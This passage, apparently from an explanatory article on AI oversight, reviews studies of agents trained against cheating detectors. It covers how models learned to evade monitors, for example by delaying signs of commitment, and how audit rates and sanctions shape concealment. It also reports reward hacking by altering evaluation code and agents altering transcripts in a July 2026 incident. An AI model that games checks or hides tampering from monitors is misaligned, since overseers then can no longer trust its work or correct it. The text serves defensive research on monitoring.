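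A more direct method left the detector unable to flag known examples of cheating by the end of training. The researchers added the detector's score to the *loss*, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's weights. A reward only provides a score for the model's answer, but with the loss, training also works backward through the detector to find which internal changes would lower its score. Those changes don't have to affect the model's behavior.

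Wong and colleagues found that representations shifted even when the penalty was applied only through the reward, so using the reward does not guarantee that they stay the same. The two studies used different models, detectors and penalties, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Both studies support keeping the detector out of the loss.

A low detector score can mean that an agent has stopped cheating or that the detector no longer catches it. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained a language model against two detectors that measured how early in its reasoning it had settled on an answer. Settling early had been a sign of cheating. They did three training runs with each detector, and the median score at the end was zero in all six. But hidden tests showed that the model cheated on 9% to 16% of problems in three runs and on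 88% to 94% in the others. In the worse runs, it had learned to begin with generic planning, which delayed the signs of commitment without changing the answer.

The experiments also included a probe that had passed its checks before training, with an AUROC of 0.775. During training, the software read the probe at a different point in the text, where its score was almost zero from the start. All three models trained with it cheated on at least 95% of problems. Overseers should therefore test a detector in the exact setting where they will use it, and check from time to time that it still reacts to known tampering.

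### Random audits

Random inspections may deter tampering as well as reveal it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, apply the economics of law enforcement to this approach. In their model, an agent that breaks the rules also chooses how much effort to spend on hiding it. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if three conditions hold:

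- Evidence of the violation survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent cannot learn in advance which runs the overseers will audit.
- The overseers can increase the sanction as far as necessary, instead of only withholding the reward for the task.

A small invented example shows why each condition matters. Successful tampering is worth 1 to an agent. If the agent conceals it lightly, at no cost, an audit finds it 80% of the time. If the agent conceals it heavily, at a cost of 0.3, an audit finds it 20% of the time. For an audit probability a and a sanction S, the agent expects

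light concealment: 1 − 0.8 × a × S

heavy concealment: 0.7 − 0.2 × a × S

| Runs audited | Sanction | Light concealment | Heavy concealment | Best choice | Tampering caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | Light | 32% |
| 60% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.58 | Heavy | 12% |
| 4% | 100 | −2.2 | −0.1 | Don't tamper | None to catch |

Here, raising the audit rate from 40% to 60% leads the agent to hide its tampering better, so the overseers catch less of it. Gans and Holden prove that stronger audits lead agents that still break the rules to conceal more. Overseers can then catch a smaller share of those violations, but only under certain conditions. A much larger sanction deters the agent even though the overseers audit only 4% of runs.

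If heavy concealment erased all the evidence, it would be worth 0.7 to the agent, whatever the audit rate or sanction. If the agent could give up 0.1 of its payoff to learn which runs the overseers would audit, it could tamper with only the others. The overseers would have to audit more than 90% of runs to deter it, however large the sanction. This strengthens the case for choosing which runs to audit after they have ended.

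Large sanctions are risky when they are penalties in training. Hochberg shows that a fine deters concealed cheating only if the detector flags such cheating more often than honest work. Otherwise, raising the fine hurts honest agents at least as much as cheating ones. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the model could learn to hide the evidence the probe relied on, so Gans and Holden's first condition failed and heavier penalties encouraged evasion. Large sanctions are safer when they depend on evidence an agent can't change, such as a person's own measurement of the diamond's weight.

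### Evidence from agents

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 multi-step computer tasks that an agent could do honestly or by a shortcut, such as altering the code that evaluated the work. The models took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. Two DeepSeek models shared the same basic training, but the one that then learned mainly by reinforcement learning took shortcuts in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. Other parts of their later training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

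Simple restrictions on what the agents could access cut the shortcuts by 87.7% without reducing task success. This is encouraging because the restrictions didn't depend on detecting cheating, so the agents had no detector to evade.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, investigated a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. They found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

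Gans and Holden use their model to explain the incentives in that incident. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents expected to be disqualified if caught, but they would lose only credit they had little chance of earning honestly. Stopping also earned nothing, so they had no reason to prefer it.

### Keeping detectors and evidence useful

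Developers can keep some detectors out of training altogether. According to Hochberg, OpenAI does this with its monitors for misaligned behavior, and leaves the rewards of flagged samples unchanged so that training does not teach models to hide. The drawback is that the behavior continues to be rewarded until developers fix the cause. Fixing the cause is better where possible, because an agent gains nothing by concealing tampering that would earn no reward even if undetected.

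A held-out detector can also show whether a penalty has removed tampering or hidden it. Suppose the detector used in training catches 10% of concealed tampering and the held-out one catches 60%, and both have the same false alarm rate. If 4% of runs contain concealed tampering, the held-out detector will raise about 20 more alarms per 1,000 runs. If the tampering has stopped, the two should raise about the same number. Hochberg warns that similar numbers don't prove the tampering has stopped, because the agent may be evading both detectors.

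Training an agent against one detector carries a considerable risk of making similar detectors less accurate too. In Wong and colleagues' study, training against one judge lowered that judge's accuracy by 43% and the accuracy of three judges not used in training by 30% to 34%. A held-out detector, like a held-out sensor, should therefore rely on a different kind of evidence. Overseers should also avoid using the held-out detector to choose which version of an agent to keep, since that also selects for agents that evade it.

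Another option is to store records where the agent cannot reach them. This helps satisfy Gans and Holden's condition that evidence survives. Hochberg notes that, according to OpenAI, none of the tampering it observed in the July incident affected the logs its graders and monitors use. For a robot, a separate computer could save the raw sensor readings and accept no commands from the agent's network. Overseers could later examine those readings with detectors that didn't exist during training, so the agent could not have been trained against them directly. But secure storage doesn't help if the agent stages the scene that the sensors record.

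Overseers can also reward honesty when an agent fails. Hochberg's model includes a reward for reporting that a task is impossible. Suppose success earns 1 and honest work lowers the agent's net reward by 0.3. Tampering lowers it by 0.05, and concealing the tampering lowers it by another 0.05. The detector catches 90% of open tampering and 30% of concealed tampering, and caught tampering earns nothing. Overseers check 20% of reports that a task is impossible, and a report earns 0.8 unless they find it false.

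| Agent's choice | Task is possible | Task is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tamper openly | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Tamper and conceal it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Without the reward for reports, the agent does best by working honestly if it thinks the chance that the task is impossible is below about 14%, and by concealed tampering if it thinks the chance is higher. With the reward, concealed tampering is never the best choice. However, the agent will report any task that it thinks has more than about a 7% chance of being impossible, so it will give up on many tasks it could have done.

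Checking more reports reduces this waste, but only up to a point. If the overseers check half of them, a false report becomes so risky that concealed tampering is again the agent's best choice when it thinks there is a 14% to 50% chance that the task is impossible. Checking about 29% of reports is best in this example. In practice, overseers can't easily find that figure, because it depends on how often their detector misses concealed tampering.

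The timing of the reward for honest reports also matters. Hochberg simulated a single neural network that handled both possible and impossible tasks. When the reward began at the same time as the penalty for detected cheating, the network often failed to learn to report. Rewarding honest reports from the start of training prevented this in nearly all runs. Nobody has yet tested the model's predictions on a large language model or a robot, but a laboratory could do so by including some tasks it knows are impossible.
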